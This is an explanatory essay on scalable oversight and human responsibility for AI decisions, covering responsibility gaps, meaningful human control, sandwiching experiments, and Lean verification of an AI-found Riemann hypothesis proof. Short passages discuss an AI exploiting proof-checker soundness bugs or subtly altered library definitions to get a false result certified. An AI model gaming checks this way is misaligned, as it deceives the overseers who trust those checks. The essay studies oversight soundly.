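# Scalable oversight and human responsibility for superhuman AI decisions

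## What must a person understand to answer for an AI's decision?

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not produce or fully evaluate alone. A supervisor might have two AIs argue against each other, split a large question into small ones, or ask one AI to criticise what another has written. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the goal as reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that keeps working after models reach roughly human-level performance. Researchers developed these methods mainly for training AI systems, but the methods also bear on the older question, in moral philosophy and law, of whether a person who approves a machine's decision can answer for it.

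Suppose a river authority runs forty reservoirs, and an engineer must sign the operating plan before each flood season. This year an AI system wrote the plan. It contains 19,200 gate settings, one for each dam every six hours for 120 days, and rules for changing them as the forecasts change. Neither the engineer nor her colleagues could have devised it, and parts of it look wrong to them. In the third week, for instance, the plan holds water in a nearly full reservoir, where ordinary practice would be to release it. (The reason is that the released water would reach a town downstream at the same time as the flood crest from another tributary.) If she signs the plan and the town floods, people there will ask who answers for it.

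### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias named the worry that nobody can fairly answer in such a case and explained how learning machines upset the usual division of responsibility. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies in an operating manual what the machine will do, and so hands control of it to the operator. The operator then answers for the consequences as long as the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it does not. Both responsibilities depend on control, which requires an agent to know the particular facts surrounding an action and to be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives in light of them.

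A manual cannot fully describe how a machine will behave if it keeps learning while it works. In one of Matthias's examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters to suit the traffic in the building. Nobody else had enough control to be blamed fairly either, so there is a gap in responsibility.

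In a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias rejects the obvious remedy of having an expert check the machine's work and take responsibility for it. He argues that people built the machine for places that have no expert, and that nobody would need it if every machine could have one. The flood plan is a harder version of this problem, because the authority has plenty of experts but none of them can understand the plan. Matthias also says a machine's "informational advantage" over its operator is one thing that makes supervision impossible. The examples are modest (car navigation, radar-based flight control), but the phrase fits any AI that plans better than its supervisors.

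In another footnote, Matthias argues that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not help to settle who is responsible, because it does not guarantee against error. This seems hasty, since an engineer who signs for a levee also relies on flood statistics, and few would conclude that nobody answers for the levee. Some philosophers deny that machines create responsibility gaps at all. Veluwenkamp (2022) lists several of these philosophers in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, and points out that even if they are right, designers still have to make sure that the right person has the kind of control that responsibility requires.

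Matthias mentions two things people mean by "answering" for a decision: that a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, and that she is a fit target for reactions such as resentment, censure or praise. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. In that paper's account, someone who sets an AI agent to work owes others an explanation and a justification even when she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand. So the engineer may owe the town her reasons even when it would be unfair to blame her. If she vouches for a plan, meaning that she stands behind it as sound enough to act on and agrees to answer for it, she commits herself at least to explaining and justifying it.

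### Tracking and tracing

The most influential account of the control that responsibility requires came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, where diplomats and campaigners had agreed on "meaningful human control" but not on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start by arguing that having a human in the loop is not enough, because someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little.

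Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on "guidance control", which the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza worked out in 1998 as a condition of responsibility for everyday action. A person has guidance control when the mechanism that produces her decision meets two conditions. First, it must be at least moderately responsive to reasons, so that across a fair range of circumstances she recognises strong reasons to act otherwise and acts on them. Someone with agoraphobia who sees that a person outside needs rescue but cannot leave the house does not meet this condition. Second, the mechanism must be her own, meaning that she has taken responsibility for it. She sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to her because of this, and her evidence supports both beliefs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of settling an important matter by tossing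 a coin. Someone who does this knowingly cannot blame the coin and has to accept that others will hold her accountable for the outcome.

They then count the machine as part of the mechanism through which people decide. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, which requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They borrow tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. A system has to track the relevant facts as well as the reasons. They cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was relying on the snow in the background. A flood plan could fail in the same way if it protected a town only because a profitable power station stood beside it. The plan would be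 tracking the power station, and a town without one would flood.

The tracking condition requires the reasons to be human ones, but they may belong to operators, designers, legislators or anyone else along the chain, and they may be bad. Veluwenkamp raises a different difficulty about which kind of reason a system should track. Someone who believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella. If it is not going to rain, there is no normative reason, i.e. no fact that counts in favour of taking it. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, since the theories of responsibility behind the tracking condition are about those. The choice between the two kinds matters a good deal when an AI is more capable than its supervisor. If the plan departs from what the engineer would have wanted, the AI may be responding to facts she has missed or it may be wrong, and she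 may be unable to tell which.

Veluwenkamp notes a problem with normative reasons. If the danger to the town is a reason for anyone to prevent the flood, a system that tracks it does not thereby track the engineer's reasons in particular, so tracking cannot help to show that she is the one responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that someone's role connects a system to such reasons. The engineer has a duty to the town because she holds the post. They accept that this restricts the account to cases in which someone holds such a role, which is a minor limitation here.

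Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn ownership of the mechanism into a tracing condition. Philosophers use "tracing" for cases like the drunk driver, who could not control the car when it crashed but was responsible for the earlier choice to drink. They extend the idea to cases involving several people and a machine. Their condition requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have in the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards him or her because of those effects.

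The same person has to meet both requirements. The paper describes programmers who know a weapon's limits well but regard its use as the commanders' affair, and commanders who accept that the decision is theirs but overestimate the weapon. Together they have all the understanding required, but there is still a responsibility gap because no one person has both parts. The river authority could easily end up in this position if the AI's developers knew that it plans badly for rain falling on snow, but the engineer, who knew that she would have to answer for its decisions, had never heard of the problem.

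The condition requires technical understanding of the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that every action of the system must be traceable to a proper understanding, but they explain this as understanding what the system can do and how others may react. The condition does not require anyone to understand why these 19,200 settings are the right ones. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) restates the condition in much the same terms and gives a rather basic example of failure, a supervisor of an automated car who does not know the traffic rules. The condition also allows people to rely on others. A pilot should check the aircraft's systems before entering a situation in which they will decide for her, but she depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics to do so.

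This makes tracing less demanding than it first appears, but not easy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that military commanders can in practice assess everything they would need to know about an autonomous weapon, from its range to whether an enemy could tamper with its software, even when procedure requires them to. Knowing the limits of an AI that plans better than you do may well be harder. The wording leaves open whether it would be enough to understand the procedure that checks the AI, rather than the AI itself.

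### What an effective overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She has causal power, meaning she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. She has epistemic access, which they define as "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". She has self-control, so she can decide on any course open to her and carry it through. Finally, her intentions fit the role, meaning she wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due.

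"On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight" argues that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are enough to make an overseer morally responsible, but that an effective overseer also needs fitting intentions. For example, a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly is fully responsible for the result but worthless as a safeguard.

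The engineer doesn't lack self-control or good intentions, but her causal power depends on what happens if she refuses to sign. Sterz and colleagues distinguish real but unattractive options from "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference. Refusing is a real but unattractive option if the authority would then return to last year's cruder plan. It is a pseudo-option if the authority would run the AI's plan anyway.

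Most of the difficulty is in epistemic access, which includes knowing what the system is doing, what the risks are, how one could intervene and what would follow. The knowledge need not be perfect, and how much is enough depends on the context. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness as deliberate. That is reasonable for a definition that has to cover both factory robots and hiring software, but it means the definition cannot be used to settle whether the engineer knows enough.

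An experiment suggests that leaving an overseer only one choice may make her feel less responsible for the outcome. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six, or only from the four, two or one that remained after an AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one action had made the best decisions until then, and they felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to causing it. Accuracy and felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four or six actions.

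These results are feelings reported by people with little experience of drones, and people can wrongly feel blameless. But an engineer who is given one finished plan to sign is in a similar position to the group with one action, the only group in which the AI's help measurably improved decisions.

### Understanding the plan and having grounds to trust it

"Sufficient knowledge" could mean at least three different things. The engineer might understand why the plan is right. She would then grasp how the reasons for it fit together, and could explain why the nearly full reservoir should hold its water and what she would do instead if the other tributary crested a day later. Or she might have good grounds to believe that the plan is right, for example because it kept the town dry through 500 floods on a simulator that the AI's developers did not build. Or she might understand the procedure that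 checked the plan, including what the simulator models, how the testers chose the floods, and what kinds of mistake they would miss.

Good grounds without understanding is the familiar combination. With the test results in front of her the engineer is entitled to some confidence, and she may still be unable to explain a single one of the odd gate settings. She need not know much about the simulator either, since a regulator with a good record may simply have told her that the plan passed. (Whether understanding can travel from one mind to another in that way, as belief does, is less clear.)

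She could also know the procedure thoroughly and still have no good grounds to trust the plan. Suppose the simulator assumes that every gate opens on command, but the main danger this year is a jammed gate. She then learns little about that danger when the plan passes, and she can see this because she knows the procedure.

A person can understand a plan without having good reason to believe it will work. Suppose the engineer has correctly worked out the point about the two crests. A colleague then tells her, credibly but wrongly, that the gauges behind the AI's inflow forecasts have drifted. She can still explain correctly how the plan works, but she no longer has good reason to believe it will protect the town. It seems more natural to say that she understands the plan but should not sign it yet than to say that she doesn't understand it, though one might object that a grasp she cannot rely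 on is not understanding. A fluent but false explanation is more dangerous, and it would feel the same to her as understanding.

Vouching, by contrast, is an act, and she can do it in any of these states or in none, as people do when they sign what they have not read. The accounts above differ on what she needs before her signature means much. Epistemic access, as Sterz and colleagues define it, seems to require good grounds, because she must know enough about the risk and about what would reduce it. Tracing requires her to understand the system and its possible effects. Neither clearly requires her to understand why the plan is right, but the townspeople might. If answering for a decision means giving reasons, she can say that she signed because the plan passed the checks, but someone whose house has flooded may fairly want to know why the water was held back.

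### Sandwiching, and what its success would show

Researchers can find out whether an oversight protocol leads people to right answers only if somebody knows the right answers. Sandwiching therefore tests protocols on tasks that experts can already judge. Bowman and colleagues, adapting a 2021 proposal that nobody had yet tested, choose tasks on which a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts understand the task but cannot reliably do it, or check the model's attempts at it, on their own. They work with the model under the protocol until they are convinced that it performs well, and may use no help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts then compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. The researchers revise the protocol and repeat the cycle. They hope to end with a protocol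 that non-experts can use correctly at the first attempt, with "justified confidence" and no expert to catch their mistakes.

The first trial, in 2022, used a relaxed version of the design, with answer keys in place of experts and ordinary conversation with the model as the only protocol. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions, either from specialist examinations or about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for each story. With the model's help, they beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. These results come from four people per task, after the researchers excluded one person in each group who did better unaided than the model. The exclusion was sensible because the trial was meant to test non-experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to people who ask an AI in plain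 language for software that they could neither fully specify nor check.

Julian Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that if a protocol lifts non-experts to expert performance, researchers want to take that as evidence that experts using it would reach reliable superhuman performance. The river authority could test a protocol by having trainees use it to plan for three reservoirs with AI help, and having experienced engineers mark their work. Good marks would give the engineer some reason to trust the same protocol with forty reservoirs, but this would still be an extrapolation, because nobody is more expert than she is and able to mark the larger plan. The marks would also measure only whether the trainees' plans were right, so a trainee who got everything right without understanding why would pass. Sandwiching can therefore give good reasons to trust a protocol, but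 it largely doesn't test whether the people using it understand the decisions.

Bowman (2023), that trial's lead author, set a higher standard in a talk the following year, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. The aim is to use language models to reliably answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer, even if many questions stay open. Bowman hopes that every answer people rely on will ultimately rest on a situation in which "the human fully understood why that answer is correct", with the model used as a tool and given little deference. A judge who has not seen a fully satisfactory case should stay at 50-50, however much better one side has argued. If this standard were met, the engineer could explain to the flooded householder why she held the water back, rather than having to say that the plan had passed the checks.

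Bowman named two ways the hope could fail. People may have blind spots in their judgment that training can't remove. And some correct answers may have no supporting argument that a person could follow, in which case, as Bowman put it, "we're stuck". The second problem might apply to the flood plan. There may be an argument for the plan, about crests and travel times, that a competent engineer could follow in an afternoon. But the plan may instead be right because of thousands of small trade-offs that have no shorter summary. In that case, no protocol could give her the understanding that Bowman hopes for, though it might still give her good grounds to sign.

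## Can anyone vouch for a proof that no one has read?

Since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, mathematicians have accepted results that none of them could follow from end to end. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border differ. The proof supposes that some map needs a fifth colour and considers the smallest such map. Appel and Haken showed that it would have to contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then checked, for each arrangement, that any map containing it and needing five colours could be shrunk to a smaller map that also needed five, so there can be no smallest one. People devised this strategy and could explain it to each other, but nobody has read the computer's part. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) quotes Haken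 telling a congress two years after the proof that the computer could have printed it, "perhaps on 30,000 pages; but who wanted to see it?"

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had changed what they meant by a proof. Proofs had always been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could look one over from beginning to end and confirm it for herself. No one can do this for the computer's part of the four-color proof. Mathematicians believe it because a machine ran a program and reported success, and they trust the report for reasons that involve programming, circuits and physics. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rests partly on an experiment. He imagined a group of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. At first the others can check Simon's results. Later Simon starts assuring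 them that he has verified proofs too long to write out, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in their arguments. We have better evidence about computers than the Martians had about Simon, but Tymoczko thought the appeal was of the same kind. The story fits a superhuman AI better than it fitted the computers of 1976, which only did work that a patient clerk could have done with enough time.

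In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's conclusion. Someone who works through a long proof on paper depends on her eyesight and memory, but these only give her access to the argument and are not among her reasons for believing it. Burge thinks the same can hold when she gets the result from another source. He holds that a person is entitled to accept a claim she understands and that is presented to her as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to, because intelligible claims normally come from a rational source. She can have this entitlement without being able to explain it. A computer that people built to extend their own reasoning can indirectly be such a source. So she may know the four-colour theorem in the way she knows other mathematics, without an experiment being among her reasons for believing it.

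Whether such knowledge counts as empirical matters little to someone who has to answer for it. It matters more to her that Burge's entitlement lapses once there are strong enough reasons for doubt. There may well be such reasons when an AI has written millions of lines to satisfy a checking program. She then has to ask how reliable the machinery is, which Tymoczko thought she should have been asking all along.

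In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of it. The proof consisted of some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After four years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right, but that they had run out of energy and would never be able to certify it. The journal published the human part of the proof in 2005. By then Hales had started a project called Flyspeck to rewrite the whole proof in a form that a computer could check step by step, and the team finished in 2014.

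The *Annals* also adopted a rule for papers of this kind. Referees check the human part in the usual way. For the computer part, they look at how the authors guarded against mistakes, for example by writing "transparent surveyable code". Tymoczko had used "surveyable" to describe proofs, but here it describes the program.

Large computer proofs gradually became less controversial. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) attribute this to new habits, such as publishing code that others can rerun and confining the computation to a few clearly stated lemmas. Much like Tymoczko, but without his alarm, they add that these habits moved mathematics towards the natural sciences, where a well-run experiment is an acceptable source of truth.

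### What the kernel checks and what people must read

Flyspeck relied on proof assistants, programs for writing a statement and its proof in an exact language that leaves no step to the reader's judgment. The most popular one today is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, in which mathematicians build on many more results than any of them can check.

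Lean is built around a comparatively small program called the kernel. Lean turns a finished proof into one long formal expression, a proof term, and the kernel checks that every step in it follows a fixed set of rules. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The check is the same whether the proof's author is careful, dishonest or an AI. People have to trust only the kernel and the computer it runs on, so they no longer have to read the proof or trust its author or referees.

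Someone still has to read the statement being proved, because a kernel cannot tell whether it means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean advocate, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. Buzzard writes this in Lean in the obvious way and the code compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. Klowden and Tao describe a more awkward case, in which an AI makes the same mistake and returns a formally certified proof that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

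Some statements are far longer than Fermat's. At the time of Buzzard's post, stating the Hodge conjecture took more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Lean's standard library. The company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of those definitions, and thought the best evidence for them was that Axiom's system had managed to prove the theorem. This evidence has some force, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so unprovable. But it leaves the person who vouches for the proof in an odd position, because she is relying on the proof's existence as evidence that the theorem was stated correctly.

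Formal code can also prove a true statement that is weaker than the headline result, because a kernel verifies only the proposition in the code. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) suggests distinguishing between the proposition in the code, the theorem in the paper and the achievement in the announcement.

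### Seventeen million lines

The hardest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line in the complex plane. This would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

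The AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had no paper, only 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge said that a written version ran to over 250,000 pages and would be "slop", but later admitted that the page count was a joke and the real one was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge could not vouch for the proof as a reader either. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and notes that no human has read all of the code.

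The people who maintain Lean and its standard library, Mathlib, took one day to vouch for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declare "full confidence" in the proof and certify it on four criteria that Buzzard had posted eight days before the release.

The first criterion is that the formal statement is the right one. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted. It fits on two lines of code. In ordinary notation, it covers every complex number s such that

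ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n,

and asserts that the real part of s is ½. The numbers −2(n + 1) are the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. The "+ 1" is there because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, as in Buzzard's example. The clause about s = 1 sets aside the one point where the zeta function has no value, since Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. A reader with a degree in mathematics can check this in a few minutes, though she also has to trust or check Mathlib's definition of ζ.

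The second is that the code compiles, which can be difficult to check for a large proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier Lean proof of 13 million lines, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library, and all of them obtained the same proof file. One was Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran his checks with the help of Claude Code and published a log. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error.

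The third criterion is that the code proves exactly that statement. Members of the community wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library was identical to it. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and that the 8,322 Mathlib files it relied on matched the official copies byte for byte. Klowden and Tao had pointed out that someone could in theory "hack" mathematics by subtly altering a definition in Mathlib. Sutherland's file comparison rules out tampering with a local copy, but it would not reveal a bad definition in the official one, so the experts' vetting still matters.

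The last criterion is that the proof itself is valid. The certifiers exported the proof as an inert file, so that no malicious code hidden in the source could interfere, and ran several checkers on it rather than Lean's kernel alone. Different people had written these checkers in different programming languages. One of them, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took a little over three minutes on 64.

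### Who checks the kernel?

A few months earlier, the last criterion would have been harder to trust. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what looked like a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1.) Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the proof, but it was wrong. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain complicated kind of definition, so it could accept an ill-formed expression there. Nanoda did check that part, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old and had a different bug, and the proof happened to contain an expression that got past both. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick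 to a short proof of a contradiction, from which one could prove anything. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after he reported it.

Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s, objects in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that Lean's kernel contains too much. Rival systems such as HOL Light assume very little and build the complicated kinds of definition out of simple ones, outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. He also doubts that second checkers are of much use, and writes that he knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI model specialised in security had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one of them. Paulson's objection to the kernel's size still holds, but his doubt about second checkers now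 looks too strong. The Collatz proof had relied on two unrelated bugs in two programs, and someone with up-to-date copies of both would not have been fooled.

Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that bugs that matter for soundness had been rare for years, until AI models became very good at finding them. People then began to wonder whether an AI that could not prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner had never seen one do this unless someone had asked it to. The worry is still the sort of reason for doubt that suspends Burge's entitlement, so it is fortunate that somebody acted on it.

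Breitner's remedy was con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under his close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction as long as set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker. A mistake in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still introduce errors, so Breitner had an AI translate it into the programming language Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Only a bug in quite different software would make the resulting checker, con-ron, go wrong.

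There is some circularity in this. Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude wrote con-leche and the argument that con-leche is sound. Lean's official kernel, which had bugs that summer, checked that argument. But no single checker carries the weight, and several of the others owe nothing to Claude. Whether such a chain of checkers has to end in a person is a question for later. Here it ended in a fairly short list of things that somebody had to understand:

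- Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, including its zeta function, well enough to see that it is Riemann's
- what it means for a kernel to accept a proof, and which axioms a proof may use
- which checkers ran, in which versions, and why they are unlikely to share a mistake
- what the proof about con-leche takes for granted, namely the consistency of set theory and the soundness of the tools that compile and run it.

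A number theorist who reads Lean could hold all of this in her head, but she wouldn't learn from it why the zeros lie on the line. Sienicki and Sienicki use "human-accountable assessment" only for a report by an identifiable reviewer who has checked the mathematics deeply enough to support the judgment she signs. The Riemann certification would hardly qualify, since nobody had checked the mathematics in that sense, yet it gives better grounds for belief than most referees' reports.

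### Knowing that it is true, and knowing why

"At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard told a reporter, in a remark quoted by McBurnett. Buzzard had written the criteria that the proof met, and his remark does not cast doubt on the proof. The flood engineer would be in the same position if her plan passed every conceivable test.

Terence Tao has argued for some time that this state is not good enough. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he asked his colleagues to care less about who proves a theorem first and more about "proof digestion", which means explaining, refereeing and simplifying proofs. Tao thinks the most valuable part of digestion comes when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". By that measure, a proof that no human can explain is incomplete, even if many programs have accepted it.

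Klowden and Tao give a reason beyond taste for wanting proofs that people can understand. Experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell", which includes whether it shows where the difficulty lies and what overcomes it. They can often repair a wrong sign in such an argument because they know what the step was for. An AI trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs that pass every test but from which readers learn very little. Gamburd, writing before the Riemann proof, thought AI systems would soon write proofs that no one could fathom in a lifetime, because the proof checker rewards them in training whether or not anyone can read the result.

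De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can grasp and share. They argue that a mathematician with an intelligible proof can believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle she can check the whole proof herself. Formal proofs are widely regarded as the ideal that ordinary proofs approximate, but De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the flood of AI-written formal proofs might lead mathematicians to choose another ideal.

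This argument is persuasive about what mathematicians value, but weaker about what they may believe. Anyone with about 50 GB of memory can download the Riemann proof and run con-leche on it, without taking the word of Alpöge or Anthropic. They do have to rely on hardware and software, but so do people who read proofs. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an audit that seemed to find an error in one of OpenAI's papers. Somebody then looked at the typeset page and saw that the software used to extract the text had dropped a bar over a symbol, turning a probability of failure into a probability of success.

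Readable arguments can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released a proof that people could rely on but not read, a colleague posted a readable 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and that the whole argument rested on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

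The unreadable proof has since been shortened and explained. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expected that distilling its ideas would take years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). By 30 November, McBurnett listed a version by Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic that was 58 times shorter and came with a reading guide. McBurnett also listed a 265-page exposition and a 73-page account that identifies the steps taken on trust. Something similar happened in October, after an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic problem in logic takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) records that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. So people may sometimes lack understanding of a proof only because they have not yet had time to work through it.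 But 300,000 lines is still more than people would read, and it is too early to know whether they will always come to understand such proofs later.

Another difficulty is that AI systems wrote most of the explanations. Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote the 265 pages at the direction of Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at Waterloo. The kernel checks the code but not the prose, and the two can differ. OpenAI published a long written proof about the equations of fluid flow along with a Lean version, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem in the code can still be sound, but someone who had learned the written argument, believing that Lean had checked it, would be mistaken about what she knew. One of the guides to the Riemann proof, an interactive atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki,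 links its account line by line to the code, so a reader can at least compare them.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper for its 2027 edition to come with a video in which an author explains the work. According to *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the committee requires this because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI. Whereas the *Annals* had asked whether referees could survey the code, STOC asks whether an author can explain the work. The video is a crude test of understanding, because a person can rehearse a fluent explanation that she only half understands, but a kernel cannot test an author's understanding at all.

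### Which decisions come with a statement and a checker?

The certifiers could vouch for 17 million unread lines because they had an exact statement of the claim and checkers small enough for people to examine. Experts had vetted the statement before anyone had a proof to tailor it to, and one checker was small enough to prove sound. Some AI decisions can be stated and checked this way. If an AI writes a program to sort records, people can state exactly what sorting means and ask for a proof that the program always does it. A school timetable hardly needs a proof, because anyone can check it for clashes.

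A proof could vouch for only part of the flood plan. The engineer could ask for a proof that in the simulator, for every inflow up to some chosen limit, the water in the town stays below the level of the embankment. A kernel could check that proof, and it would be more useful to her than 500 simulated floods because it would cover every inflow within the limit. But it couldn't show that the simulator resembles the river, and it would leave out the jammed gate if the simulator did. Her condition might also be incomplete, like a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that forgets to exclude zero. If she forgot to mention drinking water, a plan could satisfy the condition by emptying the reservoirs that supply it to the town.

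For many other decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner or which of two treatments to recommend, nobody can state exactly what would make the answer right, so the kernel has nothing to check.

Some claims fall in between, because they can be stated exactly but their proofs may be too long for anyone to write out. "No other schedule of gate settings does better in the simulator" could be one of these, since its proof might have to deal with every other schedule. To test it, a checker would have to question the AI instead of reading its proof.

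## How can a weak checker test a far stronger prover?

In the 1980s computer scientists began to study what someone can establish by questioning a much more powerful party she has no reason to trust. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gave the standard definition. A prover with unlimited computing power makes a claim. A verifier, whose work can grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question, exchanges messages with the prover and then accepts or rejects the claim. She may toss coins and hide the results from the prover.

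Such a procedure is an interactive proof if it is complete and sound. Completeness means that if the claim is true and the prover follows the procedure, the verifier almost certainly accepts. Soundness means that if the claim is false, she almost certainly rejects it, whatever the prover does. She can make the chance of error as small as she likes by repeating the procedure. Because soundness covers every possible prover, she does not need to know how the prover works or what its goals are. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that she only has to trust the randomness of her own coin tosses.

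One of the paper's examples comes from number theory. If you square any number below 15 that shares no factor with 15, then divide by 15, the remainder is always 1 or 4. In this sense 4 is a square and 2 is not. Anyone can check whether a number is a square in this sense when the divisor is 15, but when the paper appeared nobody knew a fast way to do it for a divisor with hundreds of digits and unknown factors.

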